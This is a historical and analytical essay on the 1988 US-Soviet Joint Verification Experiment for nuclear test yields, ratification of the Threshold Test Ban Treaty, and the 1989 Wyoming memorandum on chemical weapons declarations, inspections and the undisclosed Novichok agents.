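*Pravda* put the satellite hole 10 to 15 m from the main shaft, while Lamb calls for no more than about 10 m. The distance matters because measurement starts only when the shock front reaches the cable and crushes it. For an explosion of about 115 kt, the Los Alamos Formula works best while the front is between about 10 m and 22 m from the centre. A cable 15 m away would miss roughly the first 30% of that time. The reporter may have been rounding, and the holes may have been closer together at the bottom than at the surface. The cable in the main shaft avoided this problem, which was another advantage of using it as the standard.

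Each government kept its nuclear charge in its own country, so neither had to hand over a weapon, but the visitors still came close to one. A photograph published by the James Martin Center shows Soviet and American specialists beside the test container at Semipalatinsk in August, before the crew lowered it into the shaft. The visitors could inspect the outside of the container without learning its contents. The bomb's electromagnetic pulse posed a separate risk, but the Americans had designed their cable recorder to guard against it.

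C. Paul Robinson, the head of the US delegation to the nuclear testing talks, put the American share of the cost at about $25 million. That included the Nevada explosion, transporting equipment to Kazakhstan and drilling the satellite hole there. *Pravda* reported the Soviet share as about 20 million roubles.

### The readings from Kearsarge

The two governments exchanged their Nevada data in Geneva on 30 August, and some of the results soon reached the American press. According to the reports Lamb cites, the charge was expected to yield about 140 kt. The two American hydrodynamic measurements gave slightly more than 150 kt and slightly more than 160 kt, and the American seismic network gave about 140 kt. Van der Vink and Paine cite a *Washington Post* report of 8 September that put the CORRTEX results at around 155 to 163 kt.

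So the method that Washington considered more accurate put an American test, Kearsarge, above the 150 kt treaty limit, while the method it considered inadequate gave the expected yield. By the experiment's convention, the reading from the emplacement hole counted as the agreed yield. One of the two American readings presumably came from that hole, and both were above 150 kt, so the agreed yield was over the limit whichever reading it was.

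The State Department said the explosion was "in conformity" with the limit. Robinson said the yield was "clearly below" it and that neither government had a problem with the result. The State Department and Robinson may well have been right, but they could not have reached that conclusion from the CORRTEX readings. They must have relied on other evidence, such as the design of the charge or the seismic estimate.

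The seismic result also warrants some caution. The US formula came largely from Nevada tests of known yield, so conditions there were favourable for seismology. Even with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a 140 kt explosion could easily produce a seismic estimate from 108 to 182 kt. An estimate of exactly 140 kt was therefore partly luck, and it could not rule out a true yield of 155 kt.

### How unlikely were they?

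The State Department claimed that CORRTEX in Nevada was accurate to within 15%, an uncertainty factor of 1.15. For a true yield of 140 kt, 95% of readings should fall between about 122 and 161 kt. Lamb used this claim to calculate how surprising the two readings were. He put the chance of a single reading above 160 kt at about 1 in 40, and the chance of one reading above 150 kt and the other above 160 kt at about 1 in 300.

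Anyone with a table of the normal distribution can repeat the calculation. Estimates of yield scatter evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the distance of a reading from the true yield, in standard deviations, is

z = 1.96 × ln(reading / true yield) / ln(uncertainty factor)

1. For a reading of 160 kt, z = 1.96 × ln(160/140) / ln(1.15) = 1.87. About 3.1% of readings should be higher than this, or 1 in 33.
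2. For a reading of 150 kt, z = 0.97. About 16.7% should be higher, or 1 in 6.
3. If the two errors are independent, the chance that one particular cable exceeds 160 kt and the other exceeds 150 kt is 0.031 × 0.167, or about 1 in 200.
4. Either cable could have given the higher reading. Allowing for this raises the chance to about 1 in 110.

Lamb's first figure is close to this one, since a reading of 161 kt would have a chance of exactly 1 in 40. His second figure makes the result look somewhat rarer than the same assumptions imply. The assumptions matter more than this difference, because small changes to them shift the odds a great deal.

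| Assumption | Chance of one reading above 150 kt and the other above 160 kt |
|---|---|
| True yield 140 kt, factor 1.15, independent errors | about 1 in 110 |
| The same, but a true yield of 145 kt | about 1 in 22 |
| The same as the first row, but both cables share the same error | about 1 in 33 |
| The same as the first row, but a factor of 1.3 | about 1 in 14 |

The second row shows how much the chance depends on a rounded newspaper figure, since "about 140 kt" could easily mean 145 kt. The third row is an extreme case. The errors were probably partly shared, because both cables measured the same shock in similar rock, so if the other assumptions are right, the chance was probably between those in the first and third rows. With the *Washington Post* figures of 155 and 163 kt, the chance of two readings at least that high falls to about 1 in 440 under the first row's assumptions.

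These odds do not show whether anything went wrong, or what. The charge may have been more powerful than its designers expected. CORRTEX may also have read too high in that particular rock, or been less accurate in general than the State Department claimed. Van der Vink and Paine point out that the readings fit an uncertainty factor of 1.3 even if the true yield was well below 150 kt. At that factor, a reading of 163 kt is compatible with a true yield as low as 125 kt. But officials had promised a factor of 1.3 for Soviet sites, where they expected measurements to be less accurate than in Nevada.

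A measurement that did not depend on the shock wave could have narrowed this down. Lamb reports that the US Department of Energy decided to estimate the yield of Kearsarge, the American bomb, from its radioactive debris. A visiting team could not easily have done this, because precise results may require knowledge of the bomb's design and the debris can reveal secrets about it.

### The readings from Semipalatinsk

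The official announcement of the second explosion was much less informative. TASS, the Soviet state news agency, gave the yield only as 100 to 150 kt, the range the two governments had agreed on in advance. Seismologists made independent estimates.

*Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) used records from four stations between about 160 and 740 km from the explosion. The Lg waves gave an average magnitude of 5.97, which a formula based on Nevada tests converted to a yield of 118 kt.

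A Nevada formula should transfer to Semipalatinsk much better for Lg waves than for P waves. Hot rock under Nevada weakens P waves, so using a Nevada P-wave formula had made Soviet tests look several times too large. Lg waves are less affected because they travel mostly above that rock.

The stations also recorded strong sideways motion, which a perfectly spherical explosion in uniform rock would not produce. Priestley and colleagues suggest that the blast may have released strain stored in the rock, or that the rock may carry waves differently in different directions. Released strain can distort some seismic estimates, so analysts cannot assume that even a large, clear signal reflects only the explosion.

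The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström estimated 113 kt, close to the on-site figures. Their result and that of Priestley and colleagues differ by less than 5%, though either could have been wrong by much more. Together, the two results make it likely that the explosion was well below the limit. They also suggest that seismology could measure a large test at Semipalatinsk about as well as CORRTEX could, although one explosion is too few to show how often it would.

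The US government had more to gain from the Semipalatinsk explosion than from Kearsarge, because it now had its own on-site measurement of a Soviet test that its distant stations had also recorded. As Lamb expected, it could compare the two records to improve its estimates of the yields of past and future tests there, including the tests that had prompted accusations of cheating.

### What the governments said

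On 14 September, the day of the second explosion, the White House said that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use.

It was early to say so, since Igor Palenykh, the head of the Soviet delegation to the testing talks, told *Izvestiya* that the two sides would exchange raw data from Semipalatinsk immediately but begin examining the results in Geneva a month later. Newspapers had also published the Kearsarge readings almost a week earlier. Those readings gave little support to a claim that CORRTEX was superior to seismology, though they did not prove it ineffective, since a method with an error of 10% to 15% would still be useful.

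The word "nonintrusiveness" is harder to defend. It may have meant that the American equipment had not exposed Soviet weapon secrets, which is plausible. But a method that brings dozens of foreigners to a secret military site for months is very intrusive in the ordinary sense, and the Soviet press repeatedly contrasted it with seismic monitoring. *Izvestiya* described CORRTEX as much more expensive than seismic monitoring. The Soviet physicist V. Mikhailov told *Pravda* that the seismic method was entirely adequate and did not require the other side's personnel at the test site.

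On 15 September TASS published a less polite commentary, headlined "American Corrtex Registers American 'Violation'" in the JPRS translation. TASS said that Soviet seismic instruments had measured Kearsarge at 140 kt, which cleared the United States of the violation that CORRTEX had indicated. It also said that Washington favoured CORRTEX because the method could not monitor a complete test ban.

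The commentary was partly unfair, because a reading slightly above 150 kt does not by itself prove a violation. TASS credited the estimate of 140 kt to Soviet instruments, while press reports cited by Lamb credited it to the American seismic network. The two networks may have obtained similar figures.

But the comparison with the earlier accusations was fair. For years, American officials had treated high seismic readings from Soviet tests as evidence of "likely" violations. When an American test produced high readings, the same government accepted that measurement error could explain them, and the Soviet Union did not accuse the United States of cheating.

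Palenykh took a more conciliatory position than TASS. He said that the negotiators should look for a balanced combination of the two methods. He thought seismic monitoring would have to play the leading role, but parts of the hydrodynamic method could also be useful. He regarded the experiment as a step towards stopping nuclear tests completely, whereas the White House had said in August that the United States must continue testing as long as it relied on nuclear deterrence.

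Robinson compared the JVE to trying a product before buying it. He told reporters at Semipalatinsk that the results were good and would help the negotiations, although the Geneva teams had not yet analysed the second set.

### The unpublished yields

Outside scientists could not make the same comparison, because the US government refused to release the on-site yield of the Soviet JVE explosion. It also withheld the yields it had received in June for the five earlier Soviet tests. Van der Vink and Paine say it did so despite Soviet permission to publish.

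The Natural Resources Defense Council sued the US Department of Energy for the JVE data. Thomas Cochran, who worked for the council, testified that Viktor Karpov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, had said in July 1989 that the Soviet delegation suggested publishing the data and the Americans refused. Cochran was hardly a neutral witness, since his organisation had brought the suit. A former US ambassador to the talks declared only that the two sides had never agreed on publication, which did not rule out a US objection. The court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved.

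The secrecy hindered seismologists. In July 1989, ten months after the explosion, Ringdal and Marshall still had only the crater-forming blast of 1965 to calibrate their formulas, although both governments held on-site measurements from 1988.

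## What did the Joint Verification Experiment change?

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy organisation in Washington, the success of the JVE "led to" ratification of the TTBT. The timing is consistent with this claim, since the treaty had gone unratified for fourteen years before the explosions and entered into force a little over two years after them. But relations between the superpowers improved in almost every area during those two years, so the treaty might have been ratified anyway.

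### From the explosions to ratification

In October 1988, a month after the second explosion, it seemed that negotiators might finish a new verification protocol before Reagan left office. The Senate's intelligence committee ordered staff briefings to prepare for it, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990). The negotiators did not finish in time, and the talks passed to the George H. W. Bush administration. When a fourth round opened in Geneva in June 1989, the White House (1989) said the United States had ratified neither the TTBT nor its companion, the 1976 treaty that put the same 150 kt limit on nuclear explosions for civil engineering, because both were "not verifiable in their original form".

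Bush and Gorbachev signed new protocols to both treaties in Washington on 1 June 1990. The Senate consented by 98 to 0 in late September, and the Supreme Soviet approved unanimously in early October, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Epilogue*, a chapter from a history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency.

### What the protocol allows

Under the original treaty, each side relied on its own distant instruments and a promised exchange of data. The new protocol, printed with the treaty in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1974), adds rights of access that depend on a test's planned yield.

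| Planned yield | What the other side may do |
|---|---|
| Above 35 kt | Inspect the site to collect its own data on the rock and check the host's |
| Above 50 kt | Measure the yield hydrodynamically, by the seismic method at designated stations in the host's country, or both |
| 50 kt or less, in years with too few larger tests | Measure some of the year's largest tests hydrodynamically: two a year for the first five years, then one |

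For tests above 50 kt, a team that measures the yield hydrodynamically gives up the separate right of inspection. The rule in the third row guards against the method falling out of use. Without it, a country that tested only small devices would never have to admit a measuring team, and the other side would lose the chance to improve its seismic estimates.

Each monitored test follows a long timetable.

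1. By 1 June each year, the host forecasts how many tests above 35 kt and 50 kt it will hold in the next calendar year.
2. At least 200 days before a test, it gives the date, the location, the depth and the type of rock, and says whether the yield will exceed either threshold.
3. The other side has 20 days to say which methods it will use.
4. At least 120 days before the test, the host supplies detailed geological data. If the visitors plan a hydrodynamic measurement, it also supplies drawings of the outside of the bomb's canister.
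5. The host keeps exclusive control of the explosion. It need not wait if the visitors' equipment breaks down, unless it caused the problem.

CORRTEX works well only if the canister and the holes have a standard layout. For a test above 50 kt with a different layout, the visitors can demand a "reference test", a standard explosion that they may measure hydrodynamically. They then compare the seismic signals of the two explosions and use the difference to work out the yield of the nonstandard one. This is close to the calibration Lamb suggested in 1988.

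### Which clauses came from 1988?

Like the JVE, the protocol has visitors lower their own cables into a satellite hole and uses designated seismic stations. It also combines the two methods of measurement, as Palenykh, the Soviet negotiator, had wanted.

The differences between the JVE and the protocol may be better evidence of what the governments learned. In 1988 visitors ran cables down both holes, but the protocol provides for visitors' cables only in the satellite hole. A host would prefer this because it keeps foreign equipment farther from the weapon. For seismic measurements, the protocol expanded access by opening stations in the host's own country to visitors, which Washington had declined to use for the JVE.

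These links are inferences from comparing the two sets of rules, and some of the ideas are older than the JVE. Lamb points out that the 1976 treaty on civil explosions already allowed hydrodynamic measurements of large group explosions. In the JVE, each side tried the method at the other's weapons test site for the first time, so the experiment probably influenced the practical details more than the principle.

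### How often did anyone use the rights?

The rights applied only to tests held on or after 29 June 1991, 200 days after the treaty entered into force. For that year the United States declared two tests above 35 kt, and the Soviet Union said it would monitor both. Experts from the two countries met in Washington in February and March to plan the first visit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet equipment included tons of cable and metal tubing, and American officials had to identify and inspect every item before it went to Nevada.

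A team of 23 Soviet inspectors arrived in late June to watch the drilling. Eighteen left a month later, and the other five stayed until 10 September. Four days later, the United States set off the explosion, code-named HOYA, with the Soviet equipment still on site but no inspectors present. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the team then came back to collect its data and sign the inspection reports. The visit lasted about eleven weeks, but for more than half that time only five inspectors were there, far fewer people than in the JVE.

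The Americans prepared to do the same at Semipalatinsk, where Gorbachev had announced two tests for later in 1991. In October he declared a one-year moratorium, and the United States cancelled its visit. The tests might not have taken place even without the moratorium. Van der Vink and Paine report that Kazakhstan had ordered the site closed in August. The Soviet Union had conducted its last test in the Arctic on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force.

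The United States had demanded on-site measurement for years but never used it on a Soviet test under the treaty. The inspection agency's history describes one completed Soviet measurement, at the American test HOYA, and a planning meeting for a second. American testing stopped soon afterwards. Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992 over the Bush administration's objections, and President Clinton extended it the next year, according to the Arms Control Association's *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role*.

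### Did calibration clear the Soviet Union?

The JVE's best-documented effect was on American estimates of Soviet yields. In September 1990 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that government experts had learned more about the geology of the Soviet test sites, developed new methods of analysis and calibrated their seismic work with on-site measurements. Together, these changes had lowered the estimated yields of current and past Soviet tests.

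The committee concluded that it could "rule out any major Soviet violation" of the 150 kt limit. The record was consistent with either full compliance or a few slight violations, and the committee doubted that slight violations would have had any military purpose. The executive branch had already softened its position in its February 1990 report, which replaced the charge of "likely" violations with a statement that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. Van der Vink and Paine note that this wording left open the possibility that the Americans had misread the evidence.

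The JVE deserves only part of the credit. The committee lists calibration as one of three causes but does not say how much each contributed, and its full report of more than 100 pages remained classified. Some seismologists and the Livermore laboratory had doubted the accusations before the JVE. The experiment seems to have mattered because it gave the government a reading in Soviet rock from CORRTEX, its preferred instrument, which officials who distrusted the seismologists' constants could hardly dismiss.

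Politics may also have softened the accusation. The New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* describes how, in the same period, the Soviet Union let American experts visit sites connected with violations of the treaty on missile defences. The 1990 compliance report credited Washington's "uncompromising demand for strict adherence" with getting results. If Washington believed its pressure was working, it had less reason to pursue a doubtful charge. But better relations alone would not have lowered the yield estimates, and the committee was describing a change in those estimates.

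### Did the visits protect weapon secrets?

The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported in August 1988 that Soviet officials had agreed the previous year to reconsider their opposition to on-site verification. Their condition was a demonstration that the equipment would measure a bomb's yield without revealing its construction or composition. The Soviet Union watched that demonstration at its own test site during the JVE and signed the protocol 21 months later. This sequence is the most direct evidence that the JVE helped the treaty, because the Soviet Union had set its condition in advance.

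It is less clear that the JVE proved the visits were safe. Neither government would have publicized what its own team had learned, and a host may never discover successful spying. Two years after Kearsarge, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence still saw a threat that Soviet inspectors would try to obtain nuclear secrets. It complained that the executive branch had not completed a full assessment of the risks at the Nevada Test Site or at the places where the inspectors might stay.

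The committee relied on controls in the protocol and regarded several as essential for counterintelligence, including devices that keep measuring equipment from recording more than it should. The United States could also escort Soviet personnel at all times, restrict their travel and contacts, examine their equipment and search their baggage. Because a joint commission could amend such provisions, the committee wanted the Senate to approve any change to them. It also asked that Bush delay exchanging ratification documents until he could certify that the agencies had the money and time to prepare.

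The JVE showed both governments that they could host a foreign team on acceptable terms. That was enough for a treaty, even though the Americans still expected Soviet visitors to spy.

### The scientists' memories

Some participants thought personal contact mattered more than the instruments. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, said in a statement published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies that the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of one of the Soviet weapons laboratories, recalled an American at Semipalatinsk who admitted that he had pictured Soviet people quite differently and now could not imagine the two countries starting a war. Avrorin considered this change in attitude the JVE's most important result and said that the two sides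 had built trust step by step.

Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had never worked together before, and the James Martin Center traces their later cooperation to the JVE and the Geneva talks. But the center published these recollections as part of a history of that cooperation, and people who valued the cooperation were the most likely to contribute. Avrorin was also recalling what another man had said. Mikhailov is a slightly better witness on this point because he was not promoting the method he had gone to Nevada to test.

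Even if both men remembered accurately, the protocol does not show that trust replaced any checks. It specifies the notice period in days and the holes to the metre, and American officials planned to control whom the Soviet inspectors met. Familiarity may have made those rules easier to negotiate, since weapons specialists took part in the Geneva talks. Showing this would require evidence from the talks, such as a dispute the specialists settled because they knew each other.

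### The case against the experiment

Critics argued that the United States had spent years solving a problem it did not have. In May 1988, three months before Kearsarge, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that hydrodynamic measurement would "not provide a significantly superior yield estimation capability" compared with well-calibrated seismology. Administration witnesses told a House committee that the study was flawed. Van der Vink and Paine report that the committee asked for technical evidence and received none, and that its chairman then added a foreword to the published hearing rebuking the witnesses.

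CORRTEX also depended on the kind of judgement that officials criticised in seismology. In 1966 the United States set off a 62 kt explosion, Piledriver, in granite. Using 4.5 milliseconds of shock-wave data, analysts get yields from 45 to 175 kt, averaging 110 kt. Using a narrower selection of 3.7 milliseconds, they get 45 to 75 kt, averaging 60 kt, which is very close to the true yield. Analysts know which selection to use from experience of similar tests in similar rock, and the Americans had much less experience of Soviet rock.

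Nobody had justified the precision that Washington demanded, either. The Nixon and Ford administrations knew that seismic estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and considered this adequate. They reasoned that they would detect a sustained programme of illegal tests, and that a single undetected test would bring little military benefit. Their factor of two described the range holding 90% of estimates, so the equivalent factor for the 95% range used later is larger. Van der Vink and Paine put it at about 2.5, though a normal distribution gives about 2.3.

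The limit had little to do with verification. The director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended 75 kt, and Nixon proposed 100 kt in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the American figure because the Defense Secretary insisted on at least 150 kt. Both countries had almost two years to test at higher yields before the limit took effect. The director of Livermore later testified that the American tests of that period provided the data for the warheads of two new missiles, the MX and the Trident II. Government experts told the Senate committee in 1990 that they could think of no reason for the Soviet Union to commit minor violations, the only kind that the remaining uncertainty would hide.

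The most serious charge is that the JVE was a diversion from a complete test ban. Article I of the TTBT commits both parties to keep negotiating towards an end to all underground tests. Gaffney and the anonymous White House officials had said that work on CORRTEX would help to hold off a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine argue that this strategy worked because the institutions judging whether a test ban was verifiable also opposed further limits. They also point to 1979, when the United States proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The Soviet Union accepted a few months later, but by then Washington had imposed technology controls over the invasion of Afghanistan and decided it could not supply the equipment.

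Even ratification of the treaties in 1990 did not bring a complete test ban closer. The Bush administration told the Senate that it wanted to implement them for an unspecified period before considering further restrictions. The Senate passed a resolution supporting both continued testing and negotiations to end it.

The critics' technical case is stronger against the routine use of CORRTEX than against a single joint experiment, because the Office of Technology Assessment was describing seismology that had already been well calibrated. One shared explosion could supply part of that calibration without relying on Soviet declarations. Some officials did intend the experiment as a diversion from a complete test ban, but it is less clear that they changed the outcome. Reagan had turned down the Soviet moratorium before the JVE was proposed. The experiment probably made his opposition to a complete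 ban easier to defend in Congress, but he would have been unlikely to negotiate one even without it.

### Would the Senate have ratified without it?

Defenders of the JVE can reply that the treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate, so a sizeable minority could block it. The Senate had twice failed to complete ratification, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence attributes the delay to doubts about measuring Soviet yields. In its view, the government's inability to tell whether the Soviet Union had broken the limit was reason enough to demand stricter verification. With the new protocol, no senator voted against the treaty.

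The protocol also made it harder to hide a large test by muffling it, a problem that better seismology could not easily solve. A country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which weakens the ground waves. Before 1990, the Soviet Union would only have had to make a 300 kt test look like one of 150 kt. Under the protocol, inspectors can visit any declared test above 35 kt and would notice the cavity, so the same test would have to look like one of 35 kt, almost nine times smaller than it was. The host also needs the other side's agreement on verification before it tests above 35 kt in a cavity of more than 20,000 cubic metres, the volume of a sphere about 34 m across. The committee estimated that secretly building a cavity for a 300 kt test would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It also reported that no executive branch witness expected the Soviet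 Union to try.

The senators' doubts were real, but the executive branch had helped create them by testifying about seismic error and Soviet cheating. The Carter administration chose not to seek ratification, partly because it feared that opponents would attach conditions to the treaty that would obstruct a complete ban. No president both vouched for the seismic method and pressed the Senate for a vote. If one had, the Senate might have approved the treaty without CORRTEX. By 1988 that was no longer realistic, because Reagan had made on-site measurement his condition for supporting the treaty.

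### How much does the thaw explain?

The Soviet Union had accepted the principle of foreign inspection before the JVE, so the experiment did not bring about that change. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles and allowed inspections at the bases. It took effect on 1 June 1988, eleven weeks before Kearsarge. The two countries had conducted more than 850 inspections under the treaty by 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists, whose history of the inspection agency calls the treaty a template for later agreements. Private American seismic stations had also been operating in Kazakhstan since 1986.

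Moscow's wish not to offend Washington during larger arms talks also helps to explain why it accepted CORRTEX. The concession was also becoming smaller, because testing at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, was coming to an end. Van der Vink and Paine recount that two underground tests leaked radioactive material in February 1989 and that a cloud drifted over a nearby town. Kazakhs organised a movement to close the test site, and one of its leaders won a seat in the new Soviet parliament. Early in 1990 Moscow announced that it would move testing from Kazakhstan to the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya over three years. The last nuclear test at Semipalatinsk had already taken place when Gorbachev signed the protocol that June.

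The thaw is a less convincing explanation for the change in Washington. Warmer relations made a treaty attractive, but the administration still had to tell the Senate how accurately it could measure a Soviet test. The on-site reading from Semipalatinsk and the Soviet data exchanged in 1988 helped it do that. The reading was more useful for re-examining the tests of the previous twelve years, most of which had taken place in Kazakhstan and had led to the accusations of cheating. It was of limited use for future tests, because the rock at Novaya Zemlya would have needed its own calibration.

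## What did the 1989 Wyoming memorandum reveal and miss?

Until 1987 the Soviet Union would not confirm that it had chemical weapons. By the end of 1989 it had given the United States a figure for its whole stockpile, under the memorandum that Baker and Shevardnadze signed in Wyoming. US officials doubted the figure. Soviet chemists had also developed a new family of nerve agents, later called Novichok, which Moscow did not acknowledge.

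### The visits of 1987 and 1988

In 1983 the United States invited foreign experts to its chemical weapons depot at Tooele, Utah, and the Soviet Union declined to send any. But in spring 1987 the Soviet Union admitted having chemical weapons and announced that it had stopped making them. On 3 and 4 October it opened Shikhany, a military chemical site near the lower Volga, to more than 130 people from 45 states, according to a Soviet paper for the Conference on Disarmament. The visitors saw 19 specimens of chemical weapons, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Put Chemical Arms on Display* reported, and watched their hosts destroy a lethal agent.

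The visitors could not tell what their hosts had left out. NZPA-AFP's *Display of Soviet chemical weapons* reports that some Western military experts doubted the claim that they had seen every type. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets See New U.S. Chemical Arms as Threat*, the Soviet commander Vladimir Pikalov says his country had "no special types of chemical weapons not held by the West". The chief US negotiator, Max Friedersdorf, thought the weapons on show looked outmoded, which could mean either that the Soviets were hiding their newest weapons or that their stockpile was simply old.

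Soviet experts visited Tooele on 19 and 20 November, four years after turning down the first invitation. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to Visit U.S. Chemical Arms Bases* describes a programme that included a weapons bunker and the procedures for destroying old munitions. The experts said a global ban was near. Friedersdorf called that "overly optimistic", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Arms experts at odds over pact*. The negotiations took nearly five more years.

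Britain had proposed its own exchange in 1986, according to Hansard (1988), the British parliamentary record. A Soviet team visited Porton Down, the British chemical defence establishment, from 24 to 26 May 1988. Chemistry in Britain's *Russian and British teams discuss chemical warfare* (1988) describes exhibits on destroying chemical agents and a 45-minute display of decontamination by British soldiers. Stars and Stripes' *Soviets accuse U.S. of actions hindering chemical arms treaty* (1988) reports that the Soviet and British envoys clashed repeatedly at a news conference there at the end of the visit. A British team made the return visit to Shikhany that summer.

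In December 1987 the Soviet Union said that its stocks did not exceed 50,000 tons of toxic agent, far below Western estimates. British officials asked for more information about this figure during the visits but received none, a minister told Parliament in December 1988 (Hansard). NZPA-AFP had put the Soviet arsenal at 510,000 to 612,000 tonnes, more than ten times the Soviet figure. Part of the gap may come from different ways of counting, because whole shells and bombs weigh much more than the chemical inside them.

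### What the two sides agreed to disclose

The Wyoming memorandum replaced this kind of guided tour with a fixed list of questions. It took effect on signature. At the same meeting, the ministers also agreed on trial measures for strategic nuclear arms. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1990) includes the memorandum's full text as an annex.

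| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Total weight of agent, the name of each chemical, and the locations of storage, production and destruction sites | Inventory of each storage site, capacity of each production site, plans for destruction, and all sites used to develop chemical weapons since 1946 |
| Access | Visits to sites that the host chose, including two industrial chemical plants | Up to 15 inspections of sites that the visitors chose |
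| Timing | Data by the end of 1989, visits from mid-1990 | Data at least four months before negotiators initialled the global ban |

Phase II had 15 inspections. Five covered declared storage and production sites. The other ten were challenge inspections, five before the initialling and five while the two legislatures considered ratification. These let inspectors go almost anywhere in the other country, declared or not, so they were the only part of the plan that could show whether a declaration was complete.

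Each side also promised to keep the other's data confidential, so other governments negotiating in Geneva could not check the declarations against their own information.

### The declarations and the first visits

On 29 December 1989 the United States declared 29,000 metric tons of chemical agent and the Soviet Union declared 40,000. The figures appear in *U.S. and International Efforts to Ban Chemical Weapons* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress.

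A declassified draft of the American declaration, *Phase I Data Pertaining to the Memorandum of Understanding*, shows how much work a declaration takes. It lists nine storage sites, agents such as sarin, VX and mustard, and components for binary weapons, in which two less toxic chemicals mix to form a nerve agent shortly before or during flight. A separate list covers recovered items whose contents or weight the drafters could not give, including old mortar rounds, a German rocket and glass bottles of mustard. Even an owner who tries to declare everything may not know exactly what it has, so a small discrepancy is weak evidence of cheating.

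Each country then visited the other three times.

| Period | Americans in the Soviet Union | Soviets in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| June 1990 | Weapons storage | A weapons storage site |
| July–August 1990 | A prototype destruction plant, bulk storage, former weapons factories and industrial plants | A private chemical plant, an arsenal that had made chemical weapons and an Army storage area |
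| January–February 1991 | Weapons storage | Chemical plants and a destruction plant |

The three Soviet visits cost the United States about $400,000, not counting salaries and some other expenses. The Americans concluded from their own visits that the Soviet Union could not destroy its stockpile without far more technology and money. The Soviet Union had built a demonstration plant at Chapayevsk in 1986, but it never opened because of local safety concerns. The American finding was useful because Moscow had promised in June 1990 to begin destroying its weapons by the end of 1992, but it did little to establish whether the figure of 40,000 tons was right.

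### Why Phase II slipped to 1994

The two countries were supposed to exchange detailed data in the spring of 1992, before delegates in Geneva finished the CWC that September. They completed the exchange only in June 1994, too late for anything learned in Phase II to change the convention's text.

Russia caused much of the delay, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994). The Russian government worried about the cost of inspections, disliked the rules on what to do with former weapons factories, and had nobody coordinating the agencies involved. The committee thought Russia might also have feared embarrassment if inspectors compared its data with its sites, but executive branch officials doubted that this had been a major reason.

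The United States had misgivings too. In March 1993 it decided to cut the inspections from 15 to 10 and drop all visits to undeclared sites. Officials hoped this would get the process moving, but some were also uneasy about how much access Russian inspectors could have in the United States. Government lawyers pointed out that the government could not guarantee access to private property without a new law. Russia still objected to the number of inspections, and in November the United States cut it to five.

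| Inspections by each side | 1989 memorandum | January 1994 procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | Up to 5 | 5, including 3 under challenge procedures |
| Challenge inspections that could go to undeclared sites | Up to 10 | None |
| Total | Up to 15 | 5 |

The two governments used the term "challenge inspection" for visits to places the host had already listed. Such visits could test short-notice procedures, and one of the three was explicitly a trial of those procedures, but they could not reveal a site missing from the list.

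The two countries struggled to carry out even the reduced plan. Russia at first rejected the Americans' technical instruments and safety equipment, then accepted the most essential safety items. The United States carried out its trial challenge inspection in late August 1994, just before the deadline. When the Senate committee reported on 30 September, neither side had carried out any of its other inspections. The committee no longer expected them to contribute much to verification, but thought they would help both countries prepare for later inspections.

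### The American objections

The Senate committee reported "significant shortcomings" in the Russian declarations. Earlier US intelligence estimates and public statements by three Russian scientists contradicted the total of 40,000 tons, but Russia repeated the figure in October 1993. Russia had also not admitted to a programme to develop binary agents, though US officials and Russian dissidents believed it had one. The State Department said the 1994 data still raised serious questions.

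American analysts disagreed about the reason. Some thought Russia meant to keep an offensive capability whatever it signed. Others suspected confusion, or a struggle between agencies that no one had the authority to settle. Russian officials might also have been holding back on all their chemical weapons commitments until they got their way over the former factories. The committee did not choose between these explanations, but it warned senators not to overlook the possibility that Russia intended to violate the CWC.

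The dispute over the total later became somewhat less important. In September 2017 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the CWC, confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of just under 40,000 tons. This does not prove that Russia had nothing more, and dissidents had claimed in the early 1990s that it was secretly destroying undeclared stocks before inspectors could find them. But the most serious omission concerned the kinds of agent Russia had developed rather than the quantity.

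### The agents called Novichok

The information came from insiders in September 1992, when Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, and his colleague Lev Fedorov wrote in *Moscow News* that Russia had developed a new and more powerful nerve agent while negotiating a ban. The authorities arrested Mirzayanov the following month and prosecuted him for revealing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994. He later described the programme in a book, *State Secrets*, which NTI's *Russia Chemical Overview* uses as the basis for a possible structure of one of the agents, A-230.

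The work was much older than the memorandum. Vladimir Uglev, another scientist from the programme, told the Associated Press that he first made the agent A-234 in 1975 (*A Cold War poison resurfaces in a quiet English town*). If he remembered correctly, A-234 had existed for 12 years when Pikalov assured the visitors to Shikhany that the Soviet Union had no special types of weapon. Pikalov could have argued that a chemical in a laboratory is not yet a weapon.

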